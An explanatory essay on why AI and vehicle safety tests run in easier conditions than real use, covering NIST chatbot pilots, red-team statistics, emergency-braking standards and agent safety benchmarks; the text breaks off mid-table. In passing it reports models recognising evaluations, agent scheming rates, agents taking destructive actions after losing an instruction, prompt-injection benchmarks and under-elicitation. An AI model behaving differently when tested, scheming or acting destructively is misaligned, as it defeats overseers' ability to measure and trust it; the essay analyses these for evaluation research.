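# AI evaluations run under easier conditions than real use

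## What it means for a test to be easier than real use

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, gave a travel-planning chatbot a risk score of 0.72 out of 10 when the questions came from a prepared list, and 2.36 when people used it to plan their own trips.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring, since the second figure includes the human testers' questionnaire answers. But averaging only the five items that NIST's annotators rated in both settings still gives 0.72 and 2.13. The prepared questions were all about a weekend outing to Baltimore, while people with their own trips to plan could ask about anything.

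Testers can't try an AI system on every case it will meet, so they use a sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, as proxies for the full range of cases. A proxy works only if the sample is representative enough. An *official evaluation* is a test whose result someone uses to certify, approve, release or publicly rank an AI system, no matter who runs the test. Examples include a certification test for an automated car, a chatbot leaderboard, and a safety test that a company runs on its own model before release.

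*Test conditions* are the circumstances in which a system is tested, such as the weather for a car, image quality for a medical classifier, or the users, tools and number of attempts for a chatbot. *Deployment conditions* are those circumstances in real use, including how often each occurs. The *condition mix* of a test or of real use is the share of cases that falls under each condition. If the test's mix is easier than the mix in real use, the result overstates how well or how safely the system works, an error called *favourable-conditions bias*.

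Easier test conditions are one cause of a wider problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. One of its examples is a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Easy conditions may explain some of a gap like that, but other things can cause one too, and telling the causes apart takes a little arithmetic.

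### The arithmetic

Sort the cases a system meets into conditions, and find out how often it succeeds in each. Its overall performance is then:

overall success = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of cases) × (success rate in that condition)

The test and real use each have their own shares. Subtract one total from the other, and the bias is:

bias = the sum, over all conditions, of (test share − deployment share) × (success rate in that condition)

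Here is an invented example, with a test run only in clear conditions:

| Condition | Success rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 100% | 70% |
| Poor | 80% | 0% | 30% |

The test score is 98%. Real success is 0.7 × 98% plus 0.3 × 80%, or 92.6%, so the bias is 5.4 percentage points. The failure rate in real use is 7.4%, which is 3.7 times the 2% implied by the test score. Over 10,000 cases, that means 740 failures where a reader of the score would expect 200.

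With only two conditions, the formula for the bias simplifies to the shortfall of poor cases in the test (30 points) times the drop in success from clear to poor conditions (18 points). If either is zero, there is no bias. A system that succeeded equally often in both conditions would get an unbiased score, whatever the mix of cases in the test.

An easier test can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second hypothetical system succeeds 97% of the time in clear conditions and 95% in poor ones. It scores below the first system on the clear-weather test, 97% to 98%, but in real use it succeeds 96.4% of the time and fails about half as often as the first.

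The formula is a simplified relative of one that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. One population can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there, and Kitagawa wanted to separate the two causes. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, her method calculates the part due to composition by multiplying each difference in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and the rest by multiplying each difference in rates by the average of the two groups' shares.

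To see why the second part matters, change the invented example. Say the test now includes 10% poor conditions, but only drizzle, and the system succeeds in 80% of those cases. In real use poor conditions make up 30% of cases and include heavy rain, so success there is 75%. The score is 96.2% and real success is 91.1%. Of the 5.1-point gap, Kitagawa's method assigns 4.1 points to the condition mix and 1.0 to the lower success rate within poor conditions. The simpler formula sets that last part to zero: it assumes that success in the test's rain carries over to real rain. How safe the assumption is depends on how finely somebody has drawn the conditions. (The method needs only shares and rates, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so a company could in principle publish the ingredients without exposing anybody's records.)

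Listing the conditions of real use is easier for some systems than for others. An automated driving system has an *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it to work in, such as dry motorways by day. A test can fairly leave out snow if the car never drives itself in snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its main example, argues that a score means little until someone states which claim it supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions.

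A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, because people can type anything. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability for every possible input is mathematically easy but proves nothing about what users will really do. Someone still has to say which population or kind of interaction the test represents, and why that fits the intended use. So for chatbots, the deployment shares in the formula are often estimates and sometimes guesses.

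### Other reasons a score can mislead

Testing more cases reduces random sampling error but not favourable-conditions bias, though the two are easy to confuse. If the invented clear-weather test had 1,000 independent cases, its 98% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. With 100,000 cases the margin would fall to about 0.09 points, so the result would look much more precise while being just as far from the real figure of 92.6%.

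Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same distinction to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, provided the prompts are roughly independent. But that bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test's. If all the harmful answers come from one type of request that the test almost never includes but real users make often, the test can find no harm even if the harm rate in real use is high. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without some argument that links the test's prompts to real ones.

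More careful statistics solve only part of the problem. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, so two models that differ clearly on the benchmark may not differ clearly on the wider set. But the wider set still resembles the benchmark, so if the benchmark contains only tidy exam questions, generalized accuracy covers only tidy exam questions too.

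Leaked test questions are a separate problem. A model that has seen the answers in its training data will do better on the test than on new cases of the same kind, even if the test's mix of conditions matches real use perfectly. Evaluators usually try to prevent this by keeping the test questions secret. NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its datasets away from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy doesn't change the mix of conditions, however, so a hidden set of clear-weather photographs still leaves out bad weather.

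Then there are systems that somebody has built to detect the test. Imagine a car whose software recognises the test track and switches to a more cautious style of driving. The weather on the track might match the weather on the road exactly, and the score would still be wrong, because the car behaves differently under identical conditions. Favourable-conditions bias needs no trick of this kind and no bad faith. (A language model may also recognise a test without anyone having built it to, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.)

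Flawed scoring can also make a result misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions multiple-choice questions that models can answer through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Kaur gives a subtler case from Anthropic's model card for its older Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published numbers.

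The line between scoring and conditions is sometimes blurry. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If real users ask open-ended questions, then a multiple-choice test has both an unrealistic input and a doubtful scoring method, and attributing the gap to only one of them would be somewhat artificial.

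### Representative tests and stress tests

A test isn't faulty just because its mix of conditions differs from real use. A *representative test* samples conditions as often as they occur in use, to estimate real rates. A *stress test* deliberately oversamples hard or hostile conditions to find failures. NIST ran something close to each in its chatbot pilot. It told its "field testers" to chat with the travel planner until they felt they had what they needed. It told its "red teamers", people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, to break the chatbot's guardrails, for instance by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

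Representative tests are poor at catching rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a model produces harm once in 10,000 cases, a test of 520 independent cases will find no harm about 95% of the time. A tester who wants to know whether the failure exists at all does better to search for it directly, because reproducing it once settles the question, while thousands of ordinary conversations without a failure can't rule it out.

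A stress test can't directly show how often a system fails in real use. In another invented case, a chatbot gives in to 20% of hostile prompts, and one conversation in 1,000 is hostile. Hostile prompts then cause harm in one conversation out of 5,000. Reading the 20% as the share of all conversations that go wrong would overstate that rate by a factor of 1,000.

A benchmark's failure rate can be misread as the probability of unsafe behaviour in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Some benchmark authors call these proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour. The paper prefers the term "observed frequency", and suggests multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is among real queries.

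A stress test doesn't need to be representative of ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They are therefore a poor sample of *production traffic*, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles, but their designers never meant them to be a good one. It is more useful to know whether they resemble real attacks, because a stress test whose attacks are weaker than real ones is also easier than real use. Kaur could find no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so this remains unknown.

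### "Easier" depends on the claim

The NIST pilot also includes a test that was harder than real use. A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 for risk on the prepared questions but only 2.80 with people planning their own meals (6.30 and 2.84 on the five items common to both settings). The prepared questions probably contributed to the gap. They included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, then for a coeliac patient, and at one point for a version that was "the more raw, the better". Few people planning dinner make all of those requests in one sitting. The test overestimated everyday risk, so the bias in the formula is negative.

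What counts as "too easy" is less obvious in a test of dangerous capability than in a test where success is good news. The developer wants to show that a model *cannot* do something, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, so a failed attempt is the reassuring outcome. Anything that holds the model back makes the developer look better, including a short time limit, missing tools, clumsy prompts, or safety training that leads it to refuse when a determined attacker would get round the refusal. Evaluators call the effort to draw a capability out of a model *elicitation*, and weak elicitation makes this kind of test too easy for the developer to pass.

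*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which each tenfold increase in the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, improved performance by roughly the same amount. This continued up to 50 million tokens. Most such tests stop well short of what an unconstrained user could use, so they probably understate what the model can do. This is a disadvantage for a company selling the model as a security tool, but it helps a company that has to show the model is harmless.

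The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice for makers of the most advanced models, commits its signatories to minimise "under-elicitation". They have to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the tools and surrounding software that its expected use would involve. Testers get access to the version with the fewest safety measures, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might produce "artificially lowered capability estimates". A representative sample of users would be the wrong standard for matching a capable attacker, since nearly all users have no interest in attacking anything.

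Developers' reports can show some of this effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the code's requirement. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber tests.

According to Kaur, the strength of a negative result as evidence depends on two rates that testers could compare but seldom report. The first is how often the testing procedure brings out a dangerous capability in a reference model known to have it. The second is how often the same procedure raises an alarm on an acceptable model. If these rates are 90% and 10%, a single campaign that raises no alarm on a new model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list would for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. If both rates are 90%, it provides no evidence. Kaur reports that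 laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often their testing brings out the capability.

### How easy conditions get into a test

Sometimes a test is easier because it leaves out a condition of real use. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 68% of the safety benchmarks used exchanges of one message and one reply, so they could not detect failures that appear only later in a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks must have included few or none of the conditions that brought out those errors.

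It is harder to notice that a test underrepresents a condition than that it leaves the condition out. Suppose that poor conditions make up 10% of the test in the invented example, and that the success rate in them is 80% both in the test and in real use. The score is then 96.2%, but failures are nearly twice as common in real use as in the test. The developer can still truthfully say that the test covers bad weather. Because the test measures a success rate for the undersampled condition, an analyst can reweight that rate by the condition's real share. If the condition is excluded, there is no measured rate, and the analyst can only put bounds on the result.

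*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a statistical method for dividing a drop in a model's performance among three possible causes. In its example, a model that predicts employment from census data is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, it may have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, or people with the same census data may have different chances of being employed in the two states. To divide up the nine-point drop, the method first finds the cases common to both states by training a second model to predict which state each person comes from and giving the most weight to people whose state is hard to predict. Cai and colleagues admit that the split between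 familiar hard cases and rare ones is partly arbitrary. It still matters because reweighting the old data may deal with the familiar cases, while the rare ones require new data.

A test can also be easier than real use because its users are easier to deal with. How well many AI systems work depends on the person using them, and real people leave out details, misread answers, change their minds or give up. Tests often replace them with a more cooperative substitute, such as a trained tester, a *simulated user* (a language model that plays the human in an interactive test) or a fixed script like the one in NIST's pilot. One line in the meal-planning script was "Actually, this is what I meant", followed by a clearly worded request for hamburgers and hot dogs for under $50. That line was written before the chatbot had answered anything, so it wasn't a reaction to a misunderstanding, and a misunderstanding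 couldn't have made the next question any less clear.

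## What test protocols and benchmarks leave out

The easiest way to look for favourable conditions is to read a test's rules and list the circumstances they allow. If a braking test's rules allow only dry roads, we know without running the test that it leaves out wet ones.

But the formula for the bias also includes how often the missing condition occurs in real use and how well the system copes with it. Suppose 10% of the emergencies a car faces happen in rain. The car passes every dry test and does just as well on dry roads in real use. Its overall success rate could then be anywhere from 90%, if it never brakes in time in the rain, to 100%, if rain makes no difference. Narrowing that range requires an experiment or crash records.

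### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Its main official evaluations are set out in a US federal standard, a UN regulation, and the ratings of Euro NCAP, a European organisation that scores new cars for safety. The rules for these evaluations are public and very exact.

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, dates from May 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) revised it that November after petitions for reconsideration. The revision, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarifies the required warning signals and corrects an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian. The government's online code of regulations carries the current text as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems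 for light vehicles*. In August 2026 it still required new light vehicles to comply from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. *FMVSS 127 whitepaper* (2026), published by VBOX Automotive, which sells vehicle-testing equipment, reports that the rule was in litigation before a federal appeals court in Washington in early 2026.

The UN text appears in full in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that would apply it to new models in Australia from November 2027. The table compares the two sets of rules for passenger cars. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface. A street with lamps gets roughly 10 lux, and full daylight gets many thousands.)

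| | US Standard 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and visibility | No precipitation, and no fog, smoke or ash that affects visibility | No heavy rain, dense fog or snow; the target must stay in view |
| Road surface | Dry, uniform and paved, with no large cracks or dips | Dry and flat, with good grip |
| Light, car ahead | At least 2,000 lux | More than 1,000 lux |
| Light, pedestrian | At least 2,000 lux, or at most 0.2 lux with headlights on | More than 2,000 lux |
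| Speed towards a stationary car, driver not braking | Any speed from 10 to 80 km/h | 20, about 40, and 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian target | Adult or child dummy that crosses, stands or walks along the road | Child dummy that crosses |
| Cyclist target | None | Adult cyclist who crosses |
| Result needed | No contact | No contact up to about 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, the car may hit a car or pedestrian at up to 35 km/h |

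Many of the smaller conditions are favourable too. In the US tests the sensors are clean, the tyres are the original ones at the recommended pressure, and the brakes are already warm. The car doesn't pass under bridges or overhead signs, and nothing except the test's own props is within 7.4 metres of either side of its path. The UN performance requirements apply only when the situation is "unambiguous", which means a straight road and a single pedestrian with no other objects close by. The car ahead can't be among the 5% of cars that reflect radar most weakly.

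Outside the track tests, the US standard requires the braking system to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when a car is ahead, but only under the same environmental and road conditions as in those tests, so it doesn't require automatic braking in the rain. The car must show a warning light if dirt blocks a sensor, or if the system adjusts itself so that it no longer meets the requirements.

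The UN regulation goes a little further by requiring that the system not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it works when conditions are worse than those listed. The manufacturer must show this to the testing body, which may run extra tests in poor conditions. But the regulation doesn't specify how well the car must brake in such conditions. Its introduction states that it "cannot cover all the traffic conditions and infrastructure features".

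### Night, and small changes to the test

The US standard includes night tests, which testers run in near-total darkness, once with dipped headlights and once with full beam. An adult dummy crosses from the right, stands in the road or walks along it, and the car must not touch it at speeds of up to 55, 60 or 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. Only the daylight tests include a child stepping out from behind parked cars, an adult crossing quickly from the left, or a car ahead.

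None of the US tests is run in light between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, so they leave out dusk and lamp-lit streets. This gap may not make the tests easier, because an unlit road is probably harder for a camera than a lit one, and a car that passes in the dark may well cope under street lamps. The rules more clearly make the tests easier by excluding driving towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and nearly in line with the car. Drivers meet that glare on any clear evening.

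The UN regulation has no night test. In September 2025, Germany proposed work on emergency braking for pedestrians at night, according to *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In January 2026, the UN working party approved a German and Japanese plan for a group to revise the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026).

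The two texts also differ in how much a manufacturer knows about the test speeds beforehand. US testers can pick any speed in the range, so a car tuned to do well at exactly 60 km/h gains little. The UN regulation names the speeds, although the testing body may choose others if it has a reason to, so a good result might not hold at slightly different speeds.

Euro NCAP staff wanted to know how sensitive their test results were to small changes, Adriano Palao, the organization's technical manager for driver assistance, explained in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. They introduced "robustness layers", which vary the standard scenarios to reflect some of the uncertainty of real driving. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the purpose as getting beyond performance under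 "idealized test conditions". The layers are part of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which took effect in January. A companion bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), begins with changes to the car's speed and initial position. Such changes can expose a system that works only in the exact standard scenario, but they don't show how it would perform in heavy rain.

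Most of Euro NCAP's 2026 frontal scenarios take place by day. MathWorks, which sells software for simulating them, lists four pedestrian scenarios that run both by day and by night. In one of them, a child emerges from behind an obstruction, a situation the US standard tests only in daylight. Euro NCAP's scenarios also include motorcyclists, which the other two sets of tests do not.

Some checks have moved from the test track to public roads. Euro NCAP now also assesses driver assistance during real driving, partly because drivers had complained about annoying warnings. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), from a European road-safety group, adds that testers now check on ordinary roads whether a car displays the right speed limit. A drive on public roads includes things that no one thought to write into a protocol, but it is a representative test only if testers choose routes and times that match how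 people drive.

### The case for fixed conditions

Testers who compare cars have good reason to keep conditions constant. If one car were tested in drizzle and another in sunshine, the weather might explain the difference in their results. A manufacturer whose car failed could blame the drizzle, and a second laboratory might not be able to reproduce the result. US law also requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that the same car passes or fails no matter who runs the test. Standard 127 therefore sets tight tolerances, requiring the car to hold its speed to within 1.6 km/h and the dummy to within 0.4 km/h.

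Rain is particularly awkward because it can obscure the sensors and also makes the road slippery. If the available grip halves, the shortest possible stopping distance doubles, however early the software detects the pedestrian. A failure on a wet road could therefore be due to the tyres rather than the software.

This is a sound argument for *fixed* conditions, but it doesn't require them to be *good* ones. The US night tests hold the darkness as steady as the day tests hold the daylight, and they even specify how to aim the headlights. Testers can standardise rain as well, at some cost: AAA, the American motoring organisation, has tested emergency braking in simulated rain. So repeatability can explain why a protocol uses a few exact conditions, but it can't by itself explain why nearly all of them are easy. (Manufacturers' interests come into it too.)

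Testing under fixed conditions is also more useful for comparing two cars than for estimating how often one will fail. Even the comparison is reliable only if the cars would rank the same in poor conditions, which a test in dry conditions can't establish.

### Medical devices

When the FDA, the US regulator, clears a medical device, it publishes a summary that usually gives some account of the testing. For *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, they found only retrospective studies, which run the software on data that a hospital has already collected. None of the 54 devices they classed as high-risk had a prospective study, which tries the device on new patients as they arrive. For 93 of the 130 devices, the summary reported no evaluation at more than one site.

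*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) covers 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and reports no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Another 148 had prospective validation, and 22 had been through a randomised trial. The FDA has authorised hundreds more since then, so the proportions may have changed.

Stored data can be easier for medical AI to interpret than data from new patients. Someone may have removed the blurred scans before the study began, and testing on old images doesn't expose the software to hurried technicians or new makes of scanner. If the data come from a single hospital, the test covers only that hospital's patients and equipment.

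FDA summaries are weaker evidence of what went untested than the braking rules are. The text of Standard 127 defines the test, so any condition it excludes is certainly missing. An FDA summary is a short report of a test, and it can leave things out. A company may have tried its device at six hospitals and published nothing about five of them. The 43% is therefore the share of devices without public evidence of clinical testing, and the share that nobody tested clinically could be lower.

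### Safety benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks in several steps. Researchers have built dozens of benchmarks to check whether agents do so safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and classifies each by how it runs its tests.

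They classed 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning the agent works in an isolated setting, often with imitation tools built for the test. In another four, the agent uses real tools inside a software container, which is closer to real use but still isolated. Only one benchmark has the agent use live systems. In the remaining one, a second language model generates the tools' replies.

The agents also have little power in most of these tests. In 26 of the benchmarks they get only a fixed, limited set of tools. Seven offer broader tools, such as the ability to run code, six let the agent plan over many steps with a lasting memory, and one allows only text. An agent with few tools may behave safely because it chooses to or because it can't do much harm, and the score doesn't show which. Li and colleagues cite a study of scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own aims) in which removing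 a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%.

None of the 40 benchmarks systematically measures how safety degrades over extended interaction. Agents in real use may run for hours, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software summarizes the earlier part of a long session. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent continues without it. Li and colleagues point to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, with no attacker involved. They suggest that future benchmarks test each agent over at least ten sessions.

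Twenty-four of the benchmarks also leave out how an agent handles ordinary, harmless requests. They score only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused to do anything would get full marks. The US braking standard avoids the equivalent problem because it also checks for needless braking. Testers drive the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and the car fails if it brakes hard.

These counts depend on some judgement, because several benchmarks fell near the border between two categories and Li and colleagues assigned each to the closest one. Every benchmark also counts equally, whether a major laboratory relies on it before each release or hardly anybody has used it. The audit covers only published benchmarks, so it leaves out the tests developers run in private. A count weighted by actual use would give a better picture of how well release decisions are supported.

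Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic settings make agents look safer than they are. They compare OpenAgentSafety, which uses containers and real tools, with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. OpenAgentSafety found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of safety-relevant tasks, even with harmless prompts. Li and colleagues give a figure of 23.9% for ToolEmu.

That comparison is weak evidence. The 23.9% figure is for the safest agent ToolEmu tested, not a typical one. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and scoring, and human checkers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified. Realism may well matter as much as Li and colleagues believe, but measuring its effect would require running the same agents on the same tasks and changing only the setting.

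They ran one experiment of their own, testing twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the safety rankings agreed. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 for unsafe behaviour on AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, making it one of the safest models on that benchmark. It scored 1.00, the worst possible, on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, at 0.74, and the safest on AgentDojo, at 0.40.

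Some of this disagreement is expected, since the four benchmarks test for different dangers. One of them, InjecAgent, also barely separated the models. Ten of the twelve scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had picked its harder setting because the standard one was too easy to produce a ranking. Still, the reversals are a reason to be wary of a single safety score, since a model can look very safe on a test that leaves out a kind of pressure it handles badly.

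### How far test prompts are from ordinary chat

Researchers can compare the wording of chatbot test prompts with what people type. In July 2026, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations.

Kaur compared prompts by turning each one into a list of numbers in two ways. The first counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it picks up shared vocabulary. The second uses a small neural network that produces similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. On both measures, a higher score means two prompts are more alike.

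| Average similarity | By vocabulary | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and ordinary queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The two methods agree closely, so the gap probably isn't a quirk of either one. The gap isn't very surprising, because prompts that all ask for something harmful will resemble one another more than they resemble requests for recipes or help with homework. The measurement alone doesn't give a harm rate for everyday conversations.

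Kaur stresses that it also does not measure the distance to real attackers, because the chat data come from ordinary use. Kaur considers building a large public collection of real attacks a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Kaur measured how far apart whole collections of prompts are and found that AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from ordinary chat (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur nevertheless describes them as covering a narrow and partly redundant region. Given these distances, they may overlap less than that description implies, though both could still miss most of the ways people ask for harmful things.

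Narrowness also affects how much a clean result is worth. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (prompts per family − 1) × (correlation between results within a family)

With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correlation is between the model's responses, so the text similarity of 0.18 can't simply go into the formula. Developers could estimate this correlation from their own test results, but Kaur finds that almost no published safety report gives it.

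## Experiments that change the weather, the input or the tools

Testers can measure how much a condition missing from a test matters by running the same system twice and changing only that condition. The difference in success between the two runs is the drop used in the formula for the bias. The experiments in this section change something other than the user, such as the weather, the spelling of a question, or the software between a model and the person typing.

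### Rain

An early example for cars is AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), which tested advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Test drivers drove at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h) towards a stationary dummy car in their lane and left the braking to the system. They did this first in dry daylight, then with water spraying onto the windscreen and the wipers running.

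| Runs that ended in a collision | Dry | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 17% |
| 35 mph | 17% | 33% |

The 33% is meaningful only in comparison with the dry runs at that speed, in which the cars hit the target 17% of the time. AAA thinks 35 mph is close to the highest speed such systems can handle.

These percentages also come from very few runs. AAA planned 12 for each cell of the table, four for each of three cars, so 17% is two collisions and 33% is four. AAA completed only ten of the wet runs at 25 mph because it stopped testing the Toyota RAV4 after the car hit the target twice, so the two collisions are 20% of the runs completed.

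AAA also stamped a mixture of dirt and insect particles onto the windscreens. At 35 mph, the cars had no collisions with dirty glass and two with clean glass. Dirt presumably doesn't help a camera, so a difference of two collisions can be due to chance. Rain also added two collisions at 35 mph, so that increase could be due to chance too.

The results for individual cars are clearer than the 33% average, which doesn't describe any of the three. The Hyundai Santa Fe never hit the target, wet or dry, and the Buick Enclave hit it twice in the dry and once in the rain. The RAV4 hit it in five of its six wet runs and in none of its eight dry ones. If rain made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. The rain therefore probably impaired the RAV4's system badly and had little effect on the other two.

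In both of its wet runs at 25 mph, the RAV4 warned the driver at the usual distance, about 77 feet from the target car, so the system had detected it, and the problems came later. In one run it began braking at 24 feet, compared with about 58 feet in the dry. In the other it began braking on time but still hit the target at nearly 12 mph.

AAA simulated rain with a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute onto the windscreen. According to *Rained Out*, AAA's press text about the tests, none of the water reached the road or the tyres. The engineers didn't spray the radar sensors either. Only the camera's view changed, so a loss of grip can't explain the extra collisions. But because the cars kept their dry grip, the test was also easier than braking in a real downpour.

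AAA describes the rain as moderate to heavy but gives no rate in millimetres per hour. For a parked car with a windscreen of about 1.5 square metres, a litre a minute is roughly 40 millimetres an hour, which is heavy rain. A moving car runs into more drops, so lighter rain would put the same amount of water on its windscreen. None of the systems warned the driver that the water was affecting it.

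AAA also tested lane keeping, with four cars at 45 mph. In 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%), the car crossed a lane marking. AAA gives no matching total for the dry runs, so the 69% doesn't show how much worse the rain made lane keeping. The RAV4 left its lane in one of its four dry runs. In the wet runs, the Volkswagen Tiguan left its lane all four times, while the Santa Fe drifted left at first and then recovered.

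### Darkness and clothing

Those were 2020 models, and newer cars may cope better with rain, as they do with darkness. In 2019, AAA drove cars towards a dummy pedestrian crossing the road at night, and none avoided it. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a repeat of the test at 40 km/h with four 2024 and 2025 models, where possible the latest versions of the cars from 2019. They avoided the dummy 60% of the time, though results varied a lot between models. A measured drop can go out of date within a few years, and an analyst who put AAA's 2019 figure into the formula today would overstate the bias.

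The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, ran its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that performance generally fell from the top grade, superior, to the middle grade, advanced, with the headlights on full beam. With dipped headlights, it fell to basic.

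The exception was a Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone and did about as well in the dark as by day. Its daytime score was therefore an unbiased guide to its performance at night, but it was the worst of the eight vehicles by day, and a buyer would still have done better with almost any of the others.

A more recent track test found the same difference between sensors. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, fitted one camera and one radar to a saloon and drove it through Euro NCAP's standard scenarios and the harder 2026 variations. They used satellite positioning to locate the target to within two centimetres and counted how often each sensor detected it at each distance. At night the camera, which depends on outside light, missed the target far more often and misjudged its distance and speed. Results for the radar, which sends out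 its own signal, barely changed.

Perez and colleagues measured only detection, so their results don't show how often a complete car would crash. They also didn't test rain or fog. Euro NCAP's variations include both, along with dirt, ice and glare, but manufacturers usually demonstrate performance under these variations with data from public roads, where nobody controls the conditions.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothing in night tests for IIHS. Three 2023 SUVs drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing, with up to three trials per combination and 167 in all. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

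The table shows how the two conditions interact in the Mazda's results. It gives the car's average cut in speed before any impact when using dipped headlights. A cut of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| The dummy's clothes | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
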